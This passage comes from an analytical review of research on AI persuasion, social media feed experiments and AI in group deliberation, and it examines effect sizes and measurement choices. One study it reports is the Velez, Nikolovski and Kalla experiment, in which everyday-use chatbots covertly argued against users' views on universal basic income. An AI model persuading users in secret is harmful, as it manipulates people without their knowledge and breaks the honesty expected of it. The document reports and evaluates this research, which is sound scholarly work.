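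Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether larger effects on support came with larger effects on signing. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across 15 conditions in 2025 (five AI models, each with three types of persuasive prompt) and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in 2026. Neither correlation was significant. The researchers conclude that research on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

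The correlations alone only weakly support that conclusion. By the method used earlier for the megastudy, the 95 per cent intervals are about −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 conditions and −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies. Pooling the two narrows the interval only to about −0.37 to 0.51, which is consistent with both no relationship and a moderately strong one.

The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced. Effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD. The differences in signing weren't all due to chance (p = 0.002), but the same test implies that chance accounts for roughly a third of the variation in signing effects between strategies. That much noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.4.

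The results on information are more convincing. In 2025, prompts to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. Yet the two kinds of prompt raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In 2026, the researchers tested two information strategies, five motivational ones and one that combined them all. Information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, while the combined strategy produced the most. A campaign that chose information for its effect on opinions would have collected about 75 fewer signatures per 1,000 conversations than one that chose the combined strategy. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because the best result out of eight is usually partly due to luck.

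Participants also rated how much they had learned. In 2025, conditions in which people reported learning more changed support more (a correlation of 0.87, with an interval of about 0.65 to 0.96) but didn't produce more signatures (−0.15, with an interval of about −0.61 to 0.39). The intervals don't overlap, so this contrast is much harder to attribute to chance. But someone who feels convinced may report both more learning and more support, which would make those two survey answers look more closely linked than they are.

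### Different people changed in different ways

Effects on attitudes and actions may differ because they occurred in different people. In exploratory analyses, effects on support were concentrated among people who hadn't already backed the petition, and effects on signing among those who had. The researchers tested whether this was only because supporters were already near the top of the opinion scale, and concluded that it wasn't.

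Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot about a petition, and 50 of them already support it. One chatbot persuades 20 of the supporters to stop putting it off and sign, but changes nobody's opinion of the petition, so signing rises by 20 percentage points and average support stays the same. Another chatbot moves the 50 non-supporters up one point on a seven-point scale, which raises average support by half a point, but none of them moves far enough to sign.

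Political scientists call these effects mobilization and persuasion. Researchers can tell them apart if they ask about support beforehand and report the results for supporters and non-supporters separately. An average across everyone combines the two effects and depends on the share of supporters in the sample.

As with opinions, a chatbot can win signatures with false claims, so a study that counts signatures still needs to check the claims.

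### Raising money for charity

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers in the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a typed conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI discussing a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

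| Conversation | Participants | Extra share of the bonus given, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3 points (interval 16.6 to 26.0) |
| Professional canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6 points (interval 1.5 to 11.6) |

One point is one penny per person, so compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised about 21p more and the canvassers about 7p more. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 points higher. A yes-or-no record of giving would have missed much of the AI's advantage. Typed chat may not suit canvassers, though, and the researchers acknowledge that people might do better in person.

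The AI in this experiment relied on information about what donations achieve. Information about the results of acting may work differently from information about an issue, so the claim that information changes minds but not behaviour is too simple. The experiment tested no other strategy, so it can't show whether another approach would have raised more money.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new gifts. In the paper's other experiments, which measured attitudes, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months but remained significant. A fading effect matters less for some actions than for opinions, because a charity keeps the money even if the donor loses enthusiasm.

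### A game that agrees with the thermometer

The 2024 megastudy appears to contradict the petition study. In Voelkel and colleagues' money game, people in the control group gave a stranger from the other party an average of 17.6 of their 50 cents, and the 25 treatments added 2.2 cents, or 4.4 per cent of the stake. As mentioned earlier, effects on these gifts had a correlation of 0.83 with effects on the feeling thermometer.

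The interval for that correlation is about 0.65 to 0.92, entirely above the interval for the petition study's 15 conditions, so the difference is probably real. The likely reason is that the game and the thermometer both measure how someone feels about supporters of the other party, and participants in the game need no further motivation to act on that feeling because they have to divide the money one way or another.

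Many people who agree with a petition won't care enough to complete the signing process. The megastudy's treatments also differed far more in their effects on animosity than the petition strategies did in their effects on signing, so a correlation is easier to detect in the megastudy.

The game is therefore a good check on whether thermometer ratings match behavior. It is weaker evidence about how partisans treat each other elsewhere, since the stakes are tiny and the stranger is anonymous. To learn whether warmer feelings lead people to hire opponents or vote for them, a researcher would have to record those decisions.

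### From clicks to votes

The table lists behavioural measures roughly in increasing order of how much they require of people and how closely they resemble ordinary political life.

| Measure | Cost to the participant | Realism | Use in the AI experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks in a task | A minute or so of boredom | Low, since the task exists only in the study | Petition study |
| Sharing a post | A few seconds and perhaps some reputation | High from a person's own account, low as a survey question | Experiments on AI fact-checks and labels asked only about willingness to share |
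| Small gift | Part of a bonus | Real charity, but money the researchers had just provided | Petition study and donation experiment |
| Petition | Name, email address and later messages | Real petition, but in a paid session | Petition study |
| Verified turnout | Time, and often a trip to a polling station | The political act itself | None of them |

Parts of the order are debatable, because 100 clicks can take more effort than giving away 10 pence. Still, the order is a reason not to assume that a measure is good because it is behavioural.

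Stated intentions don't belong in the table. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, for example, reports an experiment that measured how much of $100 people were willing to donate to a politician, not how much they donated. Intentions can also give a misleading comparison between AI and human persuaders. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments, in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. Huang and Wang published it in 2023, before most of today's chatbots existed, so it is weak evidence about whether AI or humans are more persuasive now.

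Researchers can verify turnout for everyone in an experiment without surveying them, because American states keep records of who voted. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes an experiment on about 148,000 voters around Houston, half of whom received videos, texts and postcards about election safeguards. The researchers had turnout data for all of them, but could measure trust only among the roughly 6,400 who answered a survey.

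A drawback of using turnout as an outcome measure is that it is hard to change. In a national experiment during the 2018 US midterms, text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. If about half of people would vote without the texts, reliably detecting an effect that small takes around 630,000 people per group, though adjusting for past voting would reduce that number. Analyst Institute's *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results* reports a similar gain of 0.2 percentage points from texts about polling places, at $128 for each extra vote.

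Conversations might mobilize voters better than one-way messages. Northeastern Global News (2026) notes that research on mobilizing voters has generally favoured personal contact, especially knocking on doors. In the 2026 midterms, some campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can handle thousands a day. A campaign that chose at random whom to text could check voter records afterwards to see whether the texts raised turnout.

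Such a test would have to compare everyone the campaign tried to reach with everyone it left alone. People who reply to a political text were probably more likely to vote to begin with, so counting only them would overstate the AI's effect. If 5 per cent of people replied and the conversation raised turnout among them by 4 points, the overall effect would be 0.2 points, no better than the text about polling places.

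Researchers can't check vote choice in the same way, because the ballot is secret. In their election experiments, Lin and colleagues had to ask people how likely they were to vote and for whom.

### When nobody assigns the conversation

Participants in the petition and donation experiments talked to a persuasive chatbot because researchers paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that had to fit into ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

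Over eight weeks, the chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4 per cent of those people's conversations, and 40 per cent of the people never encountered it. The group's opinions shifted by 0.034 SD. At the end, the researchers assigned another group to a single conversation of the usual paid kind, which shifted opinions by 0.36 SD.

Velez and colleagues didn't measure any political action, so nobody knows whether effects on signing or giving would shrink as much. If the effect on signing did, the 19.7-point rise in signatures would become about 2 points. Reliably detecting a 2-point rise would take more than 8,000 people per group if 30 per cent would sign anyway.

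The researchers did record how much people used the chatbot, and again what people said didn't match what they did. People with the persuasive version said they were 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it and were also less willing to recommend it. But they didn't send significantly fewer messages (the estimate was 4 fewer per person, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more). The researchers were paying everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave annoyed users little opportunity to stop using it. The survey answers were probably the better guide here to what people would have done if they had been free to choose.

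## Field experiments on social media feeds

A field experiment tests a treatment in people's ordinary lives, as Velez and colleagues did with their everyday chatbot. Social media suits this method because software already selects the posts each person sees. Researchers can change the selection for some people, leave it unchanged for others, and compare the two groups weeks or months later.

### What happened when people left Facebook

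The bluntest approach is to pay a random group of people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for a while and compare them with people who keep using Facebook as usual. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial like this with 2,246 people during France's 2022 presidential election and compares it with earlier trials.

| Trial | Well-being | News knowledge | Polarization |
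|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2018 midterm elections | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | Rose | Fell | Rose (towards other ethnic groups) |
| France, 2022 presidential election | Rose slightly | Fell | No change |

People who left Facebook had better well-being but knew less about the news, so a researcher who measured only one of these outcomes could have recommended either leaving or staying, depending on which one it was. The effect on polarization differed from trial to trial. The Bosnian trial took place around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, and its researchers suggest that people who stayed on Facebook saw expressions of remorse from other ethnic groups, while people who left mostly talked to members of their own.

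The French figures probably understate the effect of leaving Facebook, because partway through the study only 38 per cent of the people paid simply to deactivate said they hadn't looked at their feed at all.

Knowledge of current events and belief in false claims are separate outcomes. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial around the 2020 US election in which people who left Facebook became worse at recognising current events but believed three false claims slightly less. Arceneaux and colleagues describe that trial's effects on news knowledge and polarization as small and not significant. Someone who reads less news will miss true stories as well as false ones, so a quiz on recent events and a test of false beliefs can give opposite results.

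During the same election, academics worked with Meta to change users' Facebook and Instagram feeds instead of removing them. For example, they showed some users posts in chronological order and hid reshared posts from others. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced how much 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Those users saw more from the other political side and less uncivil language, but none of the eight preregistered attitudes changed, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

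### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

Meta's experiments needed Meta's permission, but researchers can now avoid that requirement by using a browser extension, a small program that participants add to their web browser. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the list of posts that X sends and forwards it to the researchers' server. An AI classifier scores the text of each post, the server reorders the posts, and the browser displays them as if X had chosen that order.

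Language models make this much more useful, because they can judge what a post expresses as well as its topic. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) first tested the idea on ready-made feeds, measuring partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and satisfaction with the feed. Piccardi and colleagues then applied it to real feeds, using a language model to count how many of the 2024 megastudy's eight outcomes each political post expressed. Posts that expressed four or more counted as hostile. For example, a post would score four if it called the other party's voters traitors, opposed any compromise with them, urged readers to drop friends who vote for that party and supported a plan to ignore a court ruling.

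The extension works only in a desktop browser, while most people use social media on their phones. The results also depend on how well the classifier captures the idea being tested. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance from two of their algorithms because it had mostly learned to detect long comments, and they didn't systematically validate another that predicted whether both parties would value a post. So if an algorithm has no effect, the idea may be wrong or the classifier may be bad at finding the right posts.

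### Ten days with more or less hostility on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, in July and August 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. (*Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.) Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. Then, for a week, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds, and the other added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

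| Change compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, survey afterwards | +2.1 (interval 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (interval −4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
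| Anger and sadness, survey afterwards | No significant change | No significant change |

The results in the first five rows would be impressive in a short survey experiment, and these come from people's own feeds. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any change, so demand effects are an unlikely explanation. But both intervals for the survey come close to zero. It's odd that adding about 11 hostile posts a day had as large an effect as moving about 85 a day out of sight. Adding hostile posts may have a larger effect per post than hiding them, or the true effects may differ and the experiments were too small to show it.

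Piccardi and colleagues found a change in emotions only when they asked about them within the feed, soon after people had seen the posts. In the later survey, they asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the previous week, and found no effect. If they had relied on that survey alone, they would have concluded that hostile posts don't make people angry.

The researchers describe their result as a change in affective polarization, but they asked participants only how they felt about the other party, so the result doesn't show whether participants also came to feel less warmly toward their own. None of the seven other political attitudes they tested changed significantly. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings toward the other party lasted.

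### Five algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues reported in March 2026, was larger and longer. Researchers from several universities submitted ideas for algorithms, a panel of judges picked three, and the organisers added two of their own, which are the first two in the table.

| Algorithm | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities |
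| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

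Recruitment was hard and cost more than $400,000. About 255,000 people started the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. The researchers think many people uninstalled it because they were confused about when they would be paid.

The preregistered analysis pooled all five algorithms and compared them with normal feeds. The table shows the survey results in standard deviations, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

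| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Social trust | +0.062 | 0.005 to 0.119 |
| Reported experience of the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 | −0.035 to 0.071 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
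| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |

On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. People rated the other party higher and their own lower by similar amounts. Social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The positive figure in the table means more trust only if the researchers reversed the raw scores, as their description of the result implies.

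The null result for support for violence is more informative than most because the interval rules out any reduction larger than about 0.015 SD, roughly a tenth of the best result in the megastudy. Affective polarization fell a little over several months of treatment in ordinary life, but support for violence didn't.

The overall effect on news knowledge was about zero, but scores on the news quiz fell by 0.15 SD among people who weren't Democrats and rose slightly among Democrats. The researchers tested many subgroup differences, but this one is hard to dismiss as chance (p ≈ 0.0001). The result is strange because one of the algorithms was designed to teach people about the news, though that algorithm didn't raise knowledge either.

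### How firm the polarization result is

Neither the paper nor its registered plan (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) corrects for testing ten main outcomes. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The polarization result, at about 0.02, would not pass, but the decline in reported experience, at about 0.002, would. The study's firmest survey result is therefore that participants reported a worse experience.

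Stray and colleagues also count time on the platforms as a significant outcome, but the registered outcome was total time across all three platforms, which fell by only 0.19 minutes a day (p ≈ 0.09). The significant changes were on individual platforms. Under the registered definition, two main outcomes passed the 5 per cent test, not three. Ten independent tests would produce at least two false positives about 9 per cent of the time, and at least three about 1 per cent of the time. Social trust is not one of the ten because it was a secondary outcome.

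The effect on the polarization index also looks weaker when its components are tested separately. The 1.5-point change in the thermometer gap isn't significant at the 5 per cent level (interval −3.0 to 0.1), and neither is the warming towards the other party or the cooling towards one's own. This doesn't invalidate the index result, but a headline shouldn't present the 1.5-point change as the significant finding.

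Only 3,739 people, about 40 per cent of the sample, answered the final survey in January 2025. Treated and control participants completed the surveys at almost the same rate, so dropouts probably didn't bias the comparison, though the results describe the sort of person who stays in the study. A bigger problem is that the researchers estimated one effect from two follow-up surveys, and about 60 per cent of the responses came from the one in the week before the November election. By then, three of the five algorithms had been changing Facebook feeds for as little as eight days.

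The six months in the paper's abstract are therefore a little misleading, because the algorithms had run for only three to four months by the final survey, and the published effect mostly reflects even shorter exposure. A separate estimate for January would show whether the effect grew, held or faded, though it would be imprecise.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points found by Piccardi and colleagues and suggest that the findings may be replicable. However, the 1.5 points are a change in the gap between two ratings, while the 2.1 points are a change in the rating of the other party alone. If about half of the 1.5 points came from warming towards the other party, the comparable figure is about 0.7 points, a third of the earlier effect. Piccardi and colleagues studied only people who saw political content on X, which might explain some of the difference. When Stray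 and colleagues left out everyone who used X, the polarization effect shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant, though this smaller sample can't show that the effect depends on X.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested a platform's existing algorithm rather than a custom one. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one showing only accounts they followed. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

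The effect of changing people's feeds on X depended on which feed they had been using. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and those whom the researchers switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved to the right on several issues.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD, not significant |
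| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | No significant change |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | No significant change |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | No significant change |
| Index of partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 SD | +0.002 SD |

A study that measured only how people feel about the parties would have found no political effect from X's algorithm. People can change their opinions on current events without changing which party they support or how much they dislike the other one. The effects on opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, who could perhaps agree with more conservative posts without changing their feelings about either party.

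Gauthier and colleagues call their result for partisanship and polarization a precise null. The interval, estimated from the p-value, runs from about −0.04 to 0.03 SD. It excludes an effect as large as the one on opinions but includes the 0.027 SD effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so the two findings are compatible.

The researchers think switching the algorithm off had no effect because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists, and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts.

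If that is right, the Meta experiment on chronological feeds couldn't have shown whether Facebook's algorithm had already changed people's politics, because removing a cause doesn't always undo its effect. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Reweighting the data for such differences didn't change the result, though the two groups may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they see.

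### Time on the platform and how people feel about it

Companies care about engagement, meaning time spent, likes, shares and comments. A platform is unlikely to adopt an algorithm that reduces animosity if it also makes users leave, so researchers have good reason to measure engagement too. The table shows the results for each algorithm in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5 per cent level.

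| Algorithm | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Minutes a day on X | Minutes a day on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* |

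Across all five, time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.20. Participants spent only about three minutes a day on X in the browsers the researchers could observe, so the rise was about 11 per cent. The team doesn't know why the platforms differ, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

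Add News had the largest effect on polarization and the worst effect on people's experience. The experience index combines questions about whether people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. News may simply be unpleasant to read, or the added posts may have pushed out things people enjoyed. The version that moved toxic posts down did almost as well on polarization without significantly worsening people's experience, and it kept them on X for longer. I would choose it from the five if the evidence could distinguish them, but the differences between their effects on polarization are well within the range of chance.

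Piccardi and colleagues' engagement results changed between versions. In their 2024 draft, neither experiment significantly changed time on X, reposts or likes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the *Science* version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that these people engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. Total likes can fall while the rate rises. Someone who used to like five of 100 posts a day, and now likes 4.4 of 80, gives fewer likes but likes a larger share (5.5 per cent instead of 5). A company that sells adverts would care about the total, while a researcher who wants to know whether people like the new feed might prefer the rate.

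High engagement also isn't evidence that a feed is good for its users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked with those in a chronological feed. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other side (0.24 SD), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). More time on a platform can therefore accompany either more or less animosity, depending on what people see there. Engagement is useful in a study as a measure of whether a change is commercially realistic, but whether people like the change needs a separate question.

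### A small effect that continues or a large one that fades

The average one-off treatment improves feelings towards the other party by 5.4 points, several times as much as any of these algorithms, but that gain mostly disappears within a week or two. Stray and colleagues argue that their smaller gain matters more because a platform can run an algorithm indefinitely.

A small effect that lasts can add up to more than a larger one that fades. If a video improves feelings by 5.4 points and three quarters of the effect disappears each week, its total effect is roughly equal to a 3.9-point improvement lasting one week. An algorithm that improves feelings by 0.7 points for as long as it runs would overtake that total after about six weeks and reach almost five times as much after six months. It could also reach everyone on the platform, whereas most people will never watch the video.

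This sum treats a small, long-lasting improvement as equal to a large, brief one, which may be wrong. If animosity matters mainly on a few occasions, such as the days after a disputed election, a well-timed video could do more. A shift of 0.7 points might also be too small to change how anyone behaves, however long it lasts.

Calling the effect "lasting" needs care because the final survey took place while the algorithms were still running. The effect may depend on continued treatment, and people's feelings might return to normal within days of getting their old feed back. Stray and colleagues suggest they measured the long-run effect because users usually adjust to a platform change within about three months. That may be true of the final survey, but not of the earlier one, which supplied most of the follow-up data. A survey two weeks after the researchers removed the extension would have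 helped to show whether the effect persists without treatment.

### What changes when everyone's feed changes

All these experiments assign individuals at random, which is the right way to learn how a different feed affects one person while everyone else's stays the same. But if X changed its algorithm for everyone at once, the people who write the posts would react too.

Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger in that case. People who are less polarized tend to share less polarizing material, so their friends' feeds would improve too. Politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write differently if hostile posts stopped reaching large audiences. The experiment gave them no such reason, because a politician with a million followers wouldn't notice if a few thousand people saw fewer of her angry posts.

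A ranking change could also have the opposite of its intended effect. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, discuss a change that Facebook made across its whole platform, supposedly to bring people closer together. The new ranking favoured posts that attracted comments and reactions. But posts about the other political side attracted especially many of these, above all "angry" reactions, so the change may have rewarded hostility. Writers would also learn to imitate whatever a bridging algorithm rewards, perhaps by phrasing an attack in compassionate language that the classifier scores highly.

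Unhappy users can also leave. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* cites research in which banned users moved to less regulated sites and saw more radical content there. If a calmer X drove its angriest users elsewhere, average animosity on X would fall without anyone's feelings changing. Researchers would have to keep surveying the people who left.

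Researchers can capture some of these reactions by randomising whole communities. Reddit, for example, could use a new ranking in 100 of its discussion forums and leave another 100 alone, so that everyone who writes in a treated forum faces the new incentives. With only 200 forums, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more between the two groups. Many people also use several forums, so the new ranking would affect some people in the control forums too. For a change across a whole country or platform, researchers may have no control group and can only compare trends before and after, when an election or a war could have caused the same shift.

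The outcomes would have to change too, because a survey of readers can't show whether writers have become less hostile. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments that their participants wrote, and plan to report how toxic these were in a companion study. That will show whether people who see calmer feeds write more calmly, which is one step in their argument for a larger platform-wide effect. Some of the team are also building feeds for users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, and could test these feeds by first offering them to a random group.

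## Group deliberation and public discussion

The feed experiments, like nearly all the others described so far, scored people individually. But committees, juries and electorates decide together, and AI can make every member of a group more accurate while making their joint answer less accurate.

### When every member improves and the group gets worse

Suppose four people estimate how many thousand homes their country built last year, first on their own and then again after all asking the same AI. The true figure is 100, and the group's answer is the average of the four estimates.

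| | Estimates | Group average | Average squared individual error | Variance of the estimates | Squared error of the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70, 90, 110, 150 | 105 | 900 | 875 | 25 |
| After asking the same AI | 90, 92, 94, 96 | 93 | 54 | 5 | 49 |

After asking the AI, all four people are closer to the truth, but the group's average is off by 7 instead of 5. When they worked alone, two people guessed too low and two too high, so their errors mostly cancelled out. With the AI, everyone guesses too low, so their errors no longer cancel out.

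Scott Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, gives the formula behind these figures, known as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the group average = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

Variance here means the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. The formula gives 900 − 875 = 25 for the group working alone and 54 − 5 = 49 for the group that asked the AI.

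Diversity makes a group wiser only when it comes from errors in different directions, so the theorem does not imply that more disagreement always helps. Romaniega (2023) argues that ability and diversity don't play equal roles in the theorem. If the people who guessed 70 and 150 had guessed 60 and 160, the variance and the average individual error would both have risen by 450, and the group's error would not have changed.

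Page also gives a version of the formula for groups of different sizes, which shows why a shared source of error is so damaging. Suppose each person's squared error averages 100, with no tendency to guess high or low. If 100 people make unrelated errors, the expected squared error of their average guess is 1. If an AI halves each person's squared error to 50 but makes their errors correlate at 0.3, the group's expected squared error rises to about 15, and recruiting 10,000 people instead of 100 would barely reduce it.

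This loss doesn't always occur in real groups. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis that measured both individual accuracy and the joint accuracy of groups of three. The table shows results for the last 15 of 30 cases, and its final column shows how accurate three people would have been if their errors were unrelated.

| Participants | Individual accuracy | Joint accuracy | Joint accuracy if errors were unrelated |
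|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| AI help on the first 15 cases only | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Another group with AI help | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |

Both groups that had AI help were more accurate than the group without it, individually and jointly. Shared errors reduced joint accuracy by 5.3 points in the group without AI, 2.6 points in the group that had AI help early and then worked alone, and 5.8 points in the other AI group. People who had early help and then worked alone therefore gained accuracy and still made different mistakes from each other. Measuring only individual accuracy would have missed this second advantage.

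### How many ideas a group considers

Many political questions have no correct answer, so researchers often measure the range of ideas instead of accuracy. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that language models favour dominant styles of writing and reasoning, and warn that people will become more alike as they rely on the same few models. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) adds that AI ideas appeal to the average writer, so people may keep using them even if the group's ideas become less varied. The writers in that study worked separately, so its findings may not apply to people who talk to each other, since they may inspire each other or conform.

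In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had AI agents write comments in simulations based on Reddit discussions. They then measured how similar the comments were in meaning, with higher scores indicating greater similarity. Human comments scored 0.225, and comments by generic AI agents scored 0.541. Giving the agents personas based on real Reddit users reduced the score only to 0.458.

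The researchers then put AI agents into discussions among 221 students. Similarity among the students' own comments fell from 0.40 without AI to about 0.30 with it, so the students covered a wider range of ideas. The AI agents' comments were repetitive, but they seem to have prompted the students to say different things. The share of students who received no reply also fell, from 63 per cent to 27 per cent with generic agents and 21 per cent with personas. This drop is good evidence of livelier human discussion only if the figures exclude replies from the AI agents.

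The students were spread over nine discussion threads across three versions of the experiment, or about three threads per version. One unusually active thread could therefore account for much of any difference between versions.

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, ran two experiments with 4,397 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the conversation with the list and posted an argument that nobody had made.

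| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct arguments per group, without the bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Distinct arguments per group, with the bot | 16.2 | 16.2 to 17.4, depending on how the researchers labelled the bot |
| Balance of participation | No change | No change |
| Feeling that the discussion was representative | Slightly lower, not significant | Lower by 0.15 to 0.19 SD in three of four versions |

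The bot supplied three arguments per discussion, and groups made one or two more than they would have without it. Some of the gain may come from people adopting the bot's points, as the researchers wanted, rather than thinking of new ones. People in the second experiment also felt they had less opportunity to take part, although the bot hadn't changed how evenly they shared the talking. Researchers would therefore have judged the bot a success if they had counted arguments but a failure if they had relied on participants' impressions.

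Neither measure shows whether the arguments were good, so a group that adds two weak arguments scores higher than one that carefully examines a single strong argument.

### Agreement as the goal

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on AI and deliberation. A team mostly from Google DeepMind built a system, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to produce agreement within groups. Five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statements. The participants rank these, criticise the favourite in writing and receive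 revised versions.

The researchers measured several outcomes across experiments with 5,734 British adults.

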